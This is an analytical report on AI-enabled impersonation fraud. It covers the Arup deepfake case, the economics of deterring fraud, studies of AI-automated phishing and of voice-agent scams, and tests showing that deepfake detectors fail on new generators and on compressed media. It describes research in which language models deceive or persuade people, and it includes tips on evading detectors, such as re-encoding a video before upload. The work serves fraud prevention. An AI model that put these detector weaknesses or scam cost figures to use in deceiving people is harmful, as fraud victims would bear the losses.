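# Deterrence economics and technical detection as responses to AI-enabled impersonation fraud

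## What is AI-enabled impersonation fraud, and what are the two ways of responding to it?

Impersonation fraud is the crime of obtaining money by posing as a person or organisation the victim trusts. Offenders have long done this by letter, telephone and email. In the AI-enabled form, they use generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) to copy a relative's voice, an executive's face or a bank's wording. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that clones a voice from three seconds of recorded speech. The two broad responses are to try to recognise the fake and to change what the fraud earns or who bears the loss when it succeeds.

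### The Arup case and the stages of a fraud

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to criminals after a video call with people he took for colleagues. The South China Morning Post reported that the fraud began with a phishing message. According to Dezeen, the message seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain and concerned a "confidential transaction". The employee had doubts at first but put them aside, Fortune (2024) reported. Everyone else on the call was fake. Police told reporters, among them Hong Kong Free Press (2024), that the offenders had taken video and audio of the real people from YouTube and imitated their voices. The employee made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts and discovered the fraud only when he raised the matter with headquarters. Arup later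 confirmed the use of "fake voices and images" in a statement published in Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) divides these attacks into eight stages, several of which involve building the imitation. Five stages are enough to examine who might have interrupted the fraud. At each of the five, the offenders used the services of another firm, an intermediary.

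The offenders in the Arup fraud first had to find a target, so they had to learn who could move money and what the finance chief looked and sounded like. They took the faces and voices from YouTube. They then made contact through an email or messaging provider, though other frauds use a telephone company, a social media platform or an advertising network. They persuaded the target over a video-conference service, using whatever AI software produced the fakes. For payment they relied on Arup's own bank, which carried out transfers ordered by an authorized employee. The last stage is cash-out, the steps that turn a victim's payment into money the offender can keep. The intermediaries at the start of this stage were the banks that held the five receiving accounts, known as mule accounts because they receive stolen money and pass it on. Ashraf notes that the money commonly moves from there through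 further accounts and into cryptocurrency, which makes cryptocurrency exchanges intermediaries too.

Ashraf puts most weight on how secrecy and a live meeting full of senior people made it awkward, during the persuasion stage, to break off and check. This had little to do with the quality of the video. That is one practitioner's reading of one case, but it fits the press accounts. The employee was suspicious, and an ordinary enquiry to head office was enough to expose the fraud, but nobody made one until the money had gone.

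### Who the offender pretends to be, and who makes the payment

Arup is an example of executive impersonation, but other kinds also recur. In a family emergency call, a caller posing as the victim's child or grandchild claims to be in trouble and begs for money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists these as "distress" scams. In bank or official impersonation, the caller typically warns that the victim's account is under attack and that the money must be moved somewhere safe. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) observes that victims in such cases often stop losing money only when their available funds run out.

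Celebrity investment adverts work differently, because the victim comes to the offender. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes one in which AI-generated content claimed that police had arrested Martin Lewis, a well-known British consumer finance expert, for encouraging his followers to use a cryptocurrency trading platform called Swiftgate Montark. Social media is a growing source of such contacts, and reported US losses to scams there were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Data Spotlight* (2026). The difference matters for prevention because a platform can examine an advert before showing it to anyone, while a call from a supposed grandson is private, live and over in minutes.

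Legal classification depends mostly on who made the payment, not on these distinctions. In unauthorised fraud, someone other than the account holder makes the payment without the holder's consent, such as with stolen card details. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the offender deceives the victim into sending the money. Arup's loss was APP fraud. In the United States, this difference determines whether the victim has a legal claim. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, explains that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects consumers when money leaves their account without consent but gives no equivalent protection when a criminal tricks them into sending it.

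The same lie can lead to APP fraud or to unauthorised fraud. A caller posing as the bank may persuade a customer to make a transfer, or to read out a one-time passcode that the caller then uses to make it. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, describes the passcode trick as a common way to get into victims' cards and digital wallets. The banks refund almost all unauthorised losses, but victims of APP fraud got back 61% of theirs in 2025.

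### Detection and incentives

A detection-centric response recognises fake media, fraudulent messages or suspicious payments. Examples include voice-clone detectors on telephone lines and the software banks use to score each outgoing transfer. An incentive-centric response changes what offenders, or the intermediaries they use, stand to gain or lose. Prison sentences and the seizure of mule accounts affect offenders. Liability rules, which decide who bears the loss from a fraud, affect intermediaries. Since October 2024, for example, the UK has required payment firms to reimburse eligible victims of APP fraud.

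A detector's true-positive rate is the share of fraudulent items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. Even with a low false-positive rate, most alarms can be false, because genuine items vastly outnumber fraudulent ones. Suppose 100 of every million calls are fraudulent, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag 90 fraudulent calls and 9,999 genuine ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be correct. The operator can require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but then the detector will miss more fraud.

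Where to set that threshold is an economic decision, and this is where the two responses meet. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss that falls on the bank if a fraudulent payment goes through, and c the cost to the bank of stopping a genuine one (staff time, an angry customer). A bank that considers only its own costs will stop the payment when

pL > (1 − p)c.

With p at 2% and c at £10, the bank stops any payment on which it stands to lose more than £490. If the customer bears the whole loss, L is zero and the bank stops nothing, however good its detector is. Real banks also worry about regulators and reputation, so L is never zero. But a liability rule raises L, and a bank with more to lose has a reason to buy a better detector and act on its results. It also has a reason to try measures that don't depend on recognising fakes, such as holding every large first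 payment to a new recipient for a day.

In a foreword to the UK Finance report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection to banks, describe mandatory reimbursement as "fundamentally reshaping incentives across the payment ecosystem". They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the arithmetic above does not depend on their word. Since liability and detection so often arrive together, asking whether a measure would still reduce fraud if the detectors got worse is more useful than asking which approach it belongs to.

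### How much money is involved

Americans reported losing about $16 billion to fraud of all types in 2025, including $3.5 billion to imposter scams, according to the FTC. Nearly $1 billion of that $3.5 billion went to people posing as businesses, especially banks, and about $920 million went to people posing as government. The FBI's total for all internet crime, which includes losses by companies, was $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. Adding the FTC and FBI figures together could count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies.

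Much impersonation fraud doesn't need AI. In the FBI's data, losses to government impersonation rose from $406 million in 2024 to $798 million in 2025, and MeriTalk (2026) mentions AI-generated voice messages among the methods. Reports of these scams to the FTC rose 40%, but a consumer notice from the FTC (2026) attributes part of the increase to text messages about unpaid road tolls.

For 2025 the FBI also published, for the first time, a breakdown of complaints that mention AI.

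| FBI category, 2025 | All reported losses ($m) | Losses in complaints that mention AI ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 8,649 | 632 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (includes executive impersonation) | 3,047 | 30 | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 2,135 | 19 | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance (includes family emergency calls) | 929 | 19 | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 798 | 7 | 0.9% |
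| All internet crime | 20,877 | 893 | 4.3% |

Family emergency calls, probably the best-known use of cloned voices, account for just over $5 million of this. The 135 complaints of business email compromise involving AI total $30 million, only slightly more than Arup lost in a single fraud. Either such cases are rare in the United States or the FBI is not hearing about them.

The AI column is hard to trust because the label means only that a complaint mentions AI. A victim fooled by a perfect clone has no reason to mention AI, which lowers the count. But the label would also cover someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" platform and never saw or heard a deepfake, and investment fraud makes up most of the total. The gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion would be the same if most investment frauds used no AI, so it does not prove the FBI's claim that many victims do not realise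 AI was involved. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reaches the same conclusion as the FBI on somewhat better grounds, citing an assessment that attackers on large financial firms had been using AI in a wide range of cyberattacks since about mid-2024. An undercount does seem more likely than an overcount, but its size is unknown.

Under-reporting affects fraud of every kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites embarrassment and fear of further harm as reasons people and institutions don't report AI-enabled fraud, and says systematic data on such harms are limited. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a project with funding from banks, telecoms firms and Meta, surveyed 5,173 US adults and found that only 13% of the scams they described had been reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Gallup estimates total losses in 2025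 at $68 billion, more than four times the FTC's count. According to a Gallup press release, it reached this figure by scaling up the average loss by the 5.8% of adults, about 300 respondents, who said a scammer had taken money from them. The median loss was $500 and the mean $5,578, so a few very large losses account for most of the estimate. The FTC's own adjustment for unreported fraud is far higher, at up to $195.9 billion for 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. None of these estimates separates AI-enabled fraud from other fraud.

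Forecasts are even weaker evidence. Marketing for detection products often cites "$40 billion by 2027", a figure from Deloitte's 2024 projection for the United States. The projection starts from $12.3 billion in 2023, which can hardly be a measurement of AI fraud, because the FBI's total for all internet crime that year was $12.5 billion and the bureau was not yet tracking AI. Nasdaq Verafin's estimate that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion in 2025 also covers fraud in general.

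### The awkward British figures

British data come from the banks' own records and do not depend on victims going to the police. APP losses rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, while unauthorised losses fell 5% to £703.4 million. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) quotes Ruth Ray, UK Finance's head of economic crime, explaining that AI "lowers the barrier to entry for criminals". But losses to impersonation scams, where one might expect AI to help criminals most, fell 12% that year, according to UK Finance (2026).

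Part of the puzzle comes from how UK Finance labels scams. Its impersonation figure covers criminals who pose as the police, a bank or another organisation. A deepfake of Martin Lewis that sells a bogus trading platform falls under investment scams, where losses rose 40% to a record £221.5 million. Impersonation may therefore have moved from phone calls to adverts. The data cannot show whether it has, because UK Finance sorts losses by type of scam and publishes no count of AI use. It also logs an investment scam when the bank confirms it, sometimes years after the first payment, so some of the 2025 rise comes from scams that began in earlier years.

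Labels are only part of the explanation, though. Losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police have fallen every year since 2021, from £137.3 million to £55.5 million, while convincing synthetic speech became cheap. UK Finance credits public campaigns and warnings at the moment of payment, but it is disputed whether the reimbursement requirement also helped. A cloned voice may add little to these calls, since few customers know what anyone at their bank sounds like. It should matter far more in frauds where an employee knows the boss, yet UK losses from those frauds also fell, by 53% to £5.6 million. That total covers only 197 cases, so a single fraud the size of Arup's, about £20 million, would have more than quadrupled it.

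## When does impersonation pay, and how has AI changed the sum?

UK losses to callers posing as bank staff or police fell while cloned voices became cheap, so the amount of this fraud must depend on more than the price of a convincing voice. Economists' standard approach to the other factors comes from *Crime and Punishment* (1968), by the American economist Gary Becker. He assumed that people commit a crime if they expect to do better from it than from spending the same time and money on something else.

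Becker wrote the value of a crime to the offender as

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

Y is the income from the crime, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the utility, or value, the offender places on each outcome. For someone who cares only about the average result, the expression reduces to Y − pf. A one-in-ten chance of a $10,000 fine then deters as much as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $100,000 fine. Becker saw that governments could save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more, because catching people is expensive and fining them is cheap. But the offender has to be able to pay. Courts can get nothing from a judgment-proof offender, who has no assets or is out of the law's reach, and people who run phone scams from another country under false names are often judgment-proof.

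### The gain from one attempt

Fraud needs a longer version of the sum, because most attempts fail and the offender rarely keeps everything the victim loses. The expected gain from one attempt is

s(1 − d)kL − c − qF.

Here s is the chance that an attempt succeeds if nothing blocks it, and d is the share of attempts that detection blocks. L is the victim's loss, and k is the share of it that the offender keeps after cash-out. The cost of an attempt, including the offender's time, is c. The last term, qF, is Becker's pf, where q is the chance that an attempt leads to punishment and F is the monetary equivalent of that punishment.

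Suppose that two attempts in a thousand succeed, the victim loses $4,000, the offender keeps half, and there is no risk of punishment. Each attempt then earns the offender an average of 0.002 × 0.5 × $4,000 = $4 before costs, or $4(1 − d) if a detector blocks a share d of attempts. If an attempt costs $1, the detector must block 75% of attempts to eliminate the profit. If it costs five cents, the detector must block 98.75%.

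In general, the fraud stops paying when the detection rate d reaches 1 − (c + qF)/(skL). The detector can miss one fraud in four and still make one-dollar attempts unprofitable, but only one in eighty when attempts cost five cents. The tolerable miss rate falls by a factor of 20, the same as the cost of an attempt. Raising the detection rate from 75% to 98.75% also means acting on weaker evidence, which stops more genuine calls and payments.

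Leaving out punishment is a reasonable simplification. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting scams, in which a stranger builds a relationship with the victim by text and then steers them into a fake investment. But even a remote risk would matter when attempts are this cheap. If one attempt in a million led to a penalty that the offender would pay $500,000 to avoid, that would add 50 cents to the cost of each attempt, and the detector in the five-cent example could miss one fraud in seven. However, q, the risk per attempt, probably falls as attempts multiply, because an arrest ends an operation whether it has made a thousand calls or a million.

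### Why scammers turn people away

The formula treats all attempts alike, but offenders put far more work into some targets than others. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) models how they choose. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes labour, and most people who reply will never pay. For the scammer, someone who corresponds for a fortnight and then backs out is a false positive.

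In Herley's model, pursuing a person who never pays costs C, and pursuing a viable one brings a net gain of G. Viable means that the person would pay and that the scammer could actually get hold of the money. Let v be the share of viable people in the pool. Pursuing everyone is profitable if vG is greater than (1 − v)C, which rearranges to

v > C/(G + C).

If one person in a hundred is viable, targeting everyone is profitable only when the gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Scammers who fall short of that have to rank people by whatever clues they have and work down the list until the next person isn't worth the effort.

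Herley found that as viable targets become rarer, the number of victims falls much faster. In one of his examples, the scammer gains nine times what a wasted attempt costs and, shown one viable and one non-viable person, picks the viable one 90% of the time. When one person in ten is viable, the best strategy is to pursue 82% of the viable ones, and about 8% of the population become victims. When one in a hundred is viable, the best strategy reaches only 34% of them, and 0.34% of the population become victims. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24, because pursuing the rest would involve too many wasted attempts. Rare victims are also harder to learn to recognise, because learning takes many examples and there are few to learn from.

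Of the scam emails in an online catalogue that Herley examined, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds and another 34% named some other West African country, even though Google was by then automatically completing the phrase "Nigerian scam". Herley argues that the absurd story saves labour because it puts off sceptical people before they take up any of the scammer's time, and the few who still reply are the most likely to pay. A more believable email would attract more replies and more victims but make less money.

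Herley's argument is elegant but incomplete. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he counted emails and had no data on which ones earned money. His paper doesn't rule out the possibility that the Nigerian story is simply what poor newcomers can afford to copy, while a small number of better emails make most of the money.

His more general claim, that scammers ration their labour, has better support. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors who had been forced to work there. The insiders described assessing each target's finances and temperament early on and dropping people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts.

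Automation lowers C in this model. Suppose, again for illustration, that a success is worth $2,000 and that a human conversation with someone who never pays costs $20. Pursuing every reply is profitable if about one in a hundred leads to a payment. If software can hold the same conversation for 20 cents, one in ten thousand is enough. The scammer can then replace the story about the prince and the secret deposit box with something plausible and talk to everyone who answers, including cautious people who used to look like too much work and people with too little money to justify a human's time.

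AI also weakens a defence that Herley proposed, which is to feed scammers decoys who seem promising but never pay. His model implies that when victims are rare, a few extra false positives like these can make a scam unprofitable. But a decoy does much less damage if it wastes 20 cents of computing rather than $20 of labour.

### What automated emails cost and earn

Experiments are needed to show how close real costs are to these hypothetical ones, and most of the evidence concerns phishing emails, which are quite different from a cloned voice on the telephone. An email with a link usually aims to steal a password, which leads to unauthorised fraud, while most of the impersonation discussed here ends with the victim making the payment. The cost figures for phishing are more applicable here than the success rates.

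Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, sent harmless imitation phishing emails to 101 people from university circles, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing. The control group received a generic scam email, and 12% clicked the link. The other groups received spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to the individual. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated ones and 56% for automated ones that a person had checked. With about 25 people in each group, these last three rates have standard errors of around 10 percentage points. The experiment therefore shows that tailored emails get more clicks than a generic one, but not whether software or experts write them better.

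The result on time is clearer. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), reports that researching and writing to one target by hand took about 34 minutes, while the computing cost of an automated email was about four cents. The 34-minute figure comes from only four targets, but the gap is so wide that the small sample hardly matters.

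Estimating the income from clicks took more guesswork because nobody has good data on how often clicks lead to payment. Heiding and colleagues borrowed a figure from legitimate online marketing, where the median share of clicks that lead to a sale is 2.35%, and used an industry estimate of $136 for the proceeds of each success. For an offender who could otherwise earn the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, they calculated a profit of $98 an hour from automated emails and $1.20 from handwritten ones. At American wages, the handwritten emails lose money. They estimate that building the software would cost about $16,000, which an offender would recover after emailing roughly 9,900 people. They say their profit figures are probably too high because the calculation leaves out the time it takes to get from a click to the money.

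The click rates were probably also too high, at least for ordinary workplaces. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on about 7,700 staff at one university, who knew that security training was under way. Automated personalised emails drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients, and generic emails from about 4%, whether a person or a language model had written them. Personalised emails that the researchers wrote themselves drew clicks from 24.2%, but they sent only 100 of these. An automated email cost less than three cents, while those the researchers wrote took about seven minutes each.

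Czybik and colleagues say personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, but some of that increase reflects who received which email. Only people with some public information online could receive a personalised one. Among people with little or moderate public information, the generic AI-written email also did better than average, with a click rate above 7%, compared with 12% to 13% for the personalised version. These subgroups must have been small, since they barely move the overall average, so the true benefit of personalisation is uncertain, though it looks closer to a doubling than a tripling.

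Applying the payoff formula to both studies gives a rough idea of how good a detector would have to be. The table uses Heiding and colleagues' figures of 2.35% and $136 throughout, values labour at $2.25 an hour, and ignores punishment and the cost of building the software.

| Emails | Click rate | Expected takings per email | Cost per email | Detection needed to remove the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
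| By hand, Heiding and colleagues | 54% | $1.73 | $1.14 | 34% |
| Automated, Heiding and colleagues | 54% | $1.72 | $0.09 | 95% |
| By hand, Czybik and colleagues | 24% | $0.77 | $0.27 | 65% |
| Automated, Czybik and colleagues | 10% | $0.32 | $0.03 | 91% |

In both studies automation pushes the requirement above 90%, but the result depends heavily on the borrowed conversion rate. The figure in the bottom row drops to 63% with the lowest rate that Heiding and colleagues considered, 0.6%, and rises to 97% with the highest, 7.9%. The last two rows also show that, at these wages, a handwritten email still earns more per recipient than an automated one, about 50 cents against 29, because it works much more often. An offender with cheap staff and a limited list of targets would therefore have a reason to keep writing by hand, unlike one with a list of millions.

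Some filters reach 90% in tests, but others fall far short. Czybik and colleagues had arranged for their emails to bypass the university's commercial spam filter, and when they tested the filter separately, it flagged one email out of 3,949. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model from 2024, flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the genuine ones. On the table's figures, that detection rate would eliminate the profit in every row. But the test included only 18 genuine emails. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of genuine mail, which no office would accept, would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 18 without a mistake.

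### Does better information make people easier to fool?

AI could lower the cost of each attempt. It could also raise s, the chance of success, by letting offenders tailor every approach to the person. The evidence for this second effect is more mixed than the headline click rates suggest.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to rate simulated phishing emails that a language model had written about their own jobs. The least detailed emails mentioned only the workplace, while the most detailed also mentioned a colleague and a shared project. Each of the three increases in detail raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled between the least and most detailed emails. Average ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by only 2.4 points out of 100 per step. Participants commented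 that details matching their routine made an email credible, and that wrong or vague details showed that it was fake. They all knew the emails were simulated, so the study is better evidence of what makes a story believable than of how many people would fall for it.

The field experiment supports this. The university staff with the most public information were the least likely to click on a personalised email. Czybik and colleagues attributed this partly to the software, which paraphrased long profiles blandly but stuck closer to the facts when it had only a few. Stronger models than the modest ones they used may not have this weakness. Prominent people may also be warier, as they clicked slightly less on generic emails too, although that difference was not statistically significant.

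### Voices and long conversations

The study that most directly measured the costs of telephone fraud is now old. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, October 2024) reported tests of software that could talk on a call and operate websites during it. The software attempted five kinds of scam five times each, with a researcher playing a victim who believed everything. Nine of the 25 attempts (36%) succeeded. Many of the failures came from misheard passwords and usernames, which later systems should get wrong less often.

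A successful scam cost less than $0.75 in computing on average, but costs ranged from $0.12 for a cryptocurrency transfer to $2.51 for a bank transfer, which worked once in five tries. If each failed attempt cost as much as the successful one, a stolen bank transfer would cost about $12.50, even with a victim who never doubts or hangs up. The 36% figure shows how often the software could complete the scam once the victim already believed the story. It is not an estimate of s, because the researchers did not test persuasion.

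All five scams would have cost less with a human caller paid $2.25 an hour, not counting the time between calls. The bank transfer call, for example, lasted about three minutes, for which that worker would earn 11 cents. Insiders from the scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to AI models. Those interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers expect falling prices to make AI the cheaper option.

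Even so, workers in the compounds were already using AI widely. All 34 insiders whom the team interviewed about it from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish their messages and draft replies. None described software running the whole relationship. However, police would find it harder to raid an operation without a building full of workers, which is a reason to automate even at equal cost. In the formula, automation would lower q as well as c.

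It might raise s too. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text with two strangers for a week. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was a language model. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the model more, and sent it at least 70% of their messages. This is the best evidence so far that software can outdo people at the slow part of a scam, but it is still thin. The difference amounts to about six people. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and they recommended a different app from the model's. Installing a free app for a new friend is also a much smaller commitment than sending that friend one's savings.

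### Was persuasion ever the bottleneck?

Everything so far assumes that an offender who fools more people makes more money. Dinei Florêncio and Herley questioned this in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012), a paper on thefts from online bank accounts. Thieves could collect enormous numbers of passwords, but a bank can usually reverse a transfer that its customer did not authorise. A thief therefore needs a mule, who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on in an irreversible form. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule bears the loss. Mules are hard to find and don't last long, so on this argument the supply of mules limits the thefts, and extra passwords are worth very little.

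If the same is true of impersonation fraud, cheap persuasion changes less than the break-even figures imply. In the illustrative example, if the offender's mules can handle ten payments a month before banks close their accounts, ten successes take 5,000 attempts without a detector and 50,000 with one that blocks 90% of attempts. At five cents each, those 50,000 attempts cost $2,500, against takings of $20,000, so the offender carries on and ten people still lose their money each month. At $1 each, they would cost $50,000 and the offender would stop. When attempts are cheap, a detector that falls short of the break-even rate may therefore not reduce the number of victims, although it forces the offender to target many more people. Losing half the mule accounts would halve the number of victims at either price. A bank that stops a suspicious payment can get some of this effect if it also reports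 the account due to receive the money.

The argument doesn't fully apply to APP fraud. Because the victim authorised the payment, the bank has less reason to reverse it, and the mule is less exposed. The police can trace a bank transfer, so the offender still needs accounts in other people's names, but the account holders don't necessarily have to take a loss.

The staffing of the compounds is also evidence against the idea that persuasion was never a constraint. In a division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff did nothing but find targets and win their trust. The other 13% were managers, technicians, money launderers and the specialists who got victims to hand over their money. No business would employ people in those proportions if persuasion took little work. But persuasion could require many workers without limiting how many people the compounds defrauded.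 The compounds could get more chat workers by trafficking them, whereas insiders described the final extraction of money as too delicate to leave to junior staff or software. Automating the work of the 87% would save their low wages, but the operation would still depend on how many victims the senior staff could handle.

The way the victim pays probably matters more than either side of this argument acknowledges. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years, so a shortage of ways to move it seems unlikely. Victims of romance-baiting typically pay in cryptocurrency after weeks of conversation, which takes a lot of time and fluency, and AI lowers the cost of both. By contrast, a caller who poses as a bank and asks for a transfer of a few thousand pounds never needed a long conversation, and still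 needs another mule account after every few victims. This may be part of the reason that cloned voices have not increased British losses from this kind of fraud.

The need for mule accounts limits fraud less when each payment is large. The criminals who defrauded Arup moved HK$200 million through five accounts, an average of about HK$40 million per account.

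## How well can software and people recognise a fake voice or face?

Cheap automated fraud stays profitable unless detectors block nearly all of it, and they must do so without blocking too many genuine calls. Tests of voice and video detectors measure both missed fakes and false alarms. Detectors usually do badly on fakes from generators that were not represented in their training data.

### What a detector learns

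A media detector is usually a neural network. Its developers train it on thousands of recordings labelled genuine or fake until it scores the fakes high and the genuine recordings low. They don't specify what it should look for, so it learns whatever separates the two groups, which is mostly small flaws left by the generators that made the fakes.

*Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) explains that different generators leave different flaws. Older speech synthesisers ended with a vocoder, a component that turns a description of a sound into a waveform, and vocoders leave breaks in the frequency spectrum and misaligned sound waves. Some newer systems work like language models and predict speech as a string of codes, which leaves rounding errors. A detector trained to find broken spectra may miss these errors. Singh and colleagues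 work for a company that sells a detector, and they report near-perfect results for it, but their explanation fits independent researchers' findings.

Many of these flaws are also faint. According to *SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a real microphone adds a little noise that synthetic speech lacks, and much of the remaining difference lies in the high frequencies. An ordinary telephone line discards everything above 4 kHz, including much of this evidence. Compression can similarly remove evidence from video. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated frame with stray edges scattered over smooth areas such as sky and smoke. After 20 rounds of simulated re-encoding by social media platforms, the stray edges are gone, and the fine detail of the fake frame looks almost the same as in the real one.

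Researchers often summarise a detector's accuracy by its equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. A rate of 0% is perfect, and 50% is no better than chance. At that threshold, a detector with an equal error rate of 5% catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. The measure helps compare detectors, but few telephone companies would want to use a threshold that flags one in twenty genuine calls.

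### New voices

*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight published voice detectors on speech from ten synthesis systems, most of them from 2025. Seven of the systems read text aloud, and three convert one person's speech into another person's voice. The test set had 53,628 short clips in English and Spanish, of which 3,028 were genuine. Sharma and Wang ran the detectors as released, without retraining.

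The best detector had an equal error rate of 28.98% and the next best 39.16%. Four of the eight scored 47% or worse. One of those, at 57.86%, did worse than chance because it tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real recordings. Sharma and Wang suspect that it had learned to tell fakes from real recordings by some quirk of its training data, such as a pattern of silences, and that this pattern was reversed in the new clips. No detector was reliable across all ten systems. One had an equal error rate of 10.2% on a text-reading system and 62.7% on a voice converter. On the hardest converter, Seed-VC, none got below 41%.

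The results on sound quality are harder to interpret. MP3 compression raised the best detector's equal error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%, but adding white noise oddly lowered it to 17.4%. This is probably because Sharma and Wang processed only the fake clips. Every clip with added noise was fake, so a detector could do well just by picking up the noise. The MP3 test has the same problem, so it is weak evidence of what compression would do if it affected genuine calls too.

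The test also can't isolate the effect of a new generator, because the detectors came with different training data. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a single detector trained on speech from three cloning systems. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on new speakers cloned by the same three systems and 24.84% on speech from eight other systems. The second test used only 326 clips, but a thirtyfold gap is far too large to be due to chance.

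Hong and colleagues also tested a voiceprint system, which checks whether a caller sounds like a particular customer. They set it to accept only one impostor in 10,000. Clones made from 20 minutes of a person's speech got past it between 43% and 83% of the time, depending on the cloning software. This weakness matters mostly for unauthorised fraud, in which the offender poses to the bank as the customer.

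### Known voices, even over the telephone

Detectors do much better when they are trained for the conditions they will face. Background noise raised the equal error rate of Hong and colleagues' detector from 0.83% to 16.24%, but adding noise to the training data brought it down to 2.55%. Banerjee and colleagues built a detector for telephone networks and tested it on speech passed through a simulated 8 kHz phone line. It was right 94.75% of the time, with an equal error rate of 5.05%, so a phone line doesn't rule out detection. But the fakes came from six systems in a 2019 benchmark, all of which were included in the detector's training, and the researchers leave unfamiliar generators to future work.

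A simulated line also omits some of what happens in a fraud. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), researchers concerned with telephone banking put fake speech into real calls, either by playing it from a loudspeaker near the handset or by feeding it directly into the call. They argue that a detector must be trained on data that has gone through this step to work on such calls.

Companies that sell detectors report much lower error rates. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), by the winning company, puts its detector first of 28 on a leaderboard that keeps the correct answers private, which makes the leaderboard more credible than most marketing. It also gives an equal error rate of 0.14% on the test recordings of ASVspoof 5, a widely used research collection. This figure is less informative about how well the detector handles new voices, because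 the best detector in Sharma and Wang's test had trained on data from ASVspoof 5 and still had an equal error rate of 29%.

### Faces and video

Liu and colleagues' video test is the harshest recent one. They collected 10,000 clips, about 70% generated or altered by AI, and put each through between one and 20 simulated re-encodings, using compression settings measured on six social media and messaging platforms. They then ran 18 detectors on the clips. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best detector, WaveRep, caught 14.1% of the fakes, the second best caught 11.4%, and none of the others caught more than 4%.

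A related measure, the AUC, helps to explain why. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. WaveRep's AUC was 0.98 on an older benchmark and 0.93 on the new videos before compression, but close to 0.5 after five re-encodings. Repeated re-encoding, as happens when a video is reposted, therefore reduced its performance far more than new generators did. For a different detector, Skyra-RL, most of the drop came from the switch to new videos. Liu and colleagues also found that ordinary camera faults, such as a lens drifting in and out of focus, produced false alarms. One detector's false-positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on genuine videos with such faults.

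The benchmark's videos are recirculated clips without sound, many showing crime, disasters or war. A live video call goes through conferencing software instead of a chain of reposts, and the offender may have to generate the fake in real time, which could make it cruder. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a detector would have caught the fake colleagues in the Arup call. It is more relevant to celebrity investment adverts, although the platform receives the advertiser's original file rather than a repost. An offender who knew this could re-encode the video five times before uploading it.

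Newer training data helps with video too. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of fake-face detectors fell from 99.6% on a standard 2019 collection to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. Training on a more recent and varied collection raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by about 10%.

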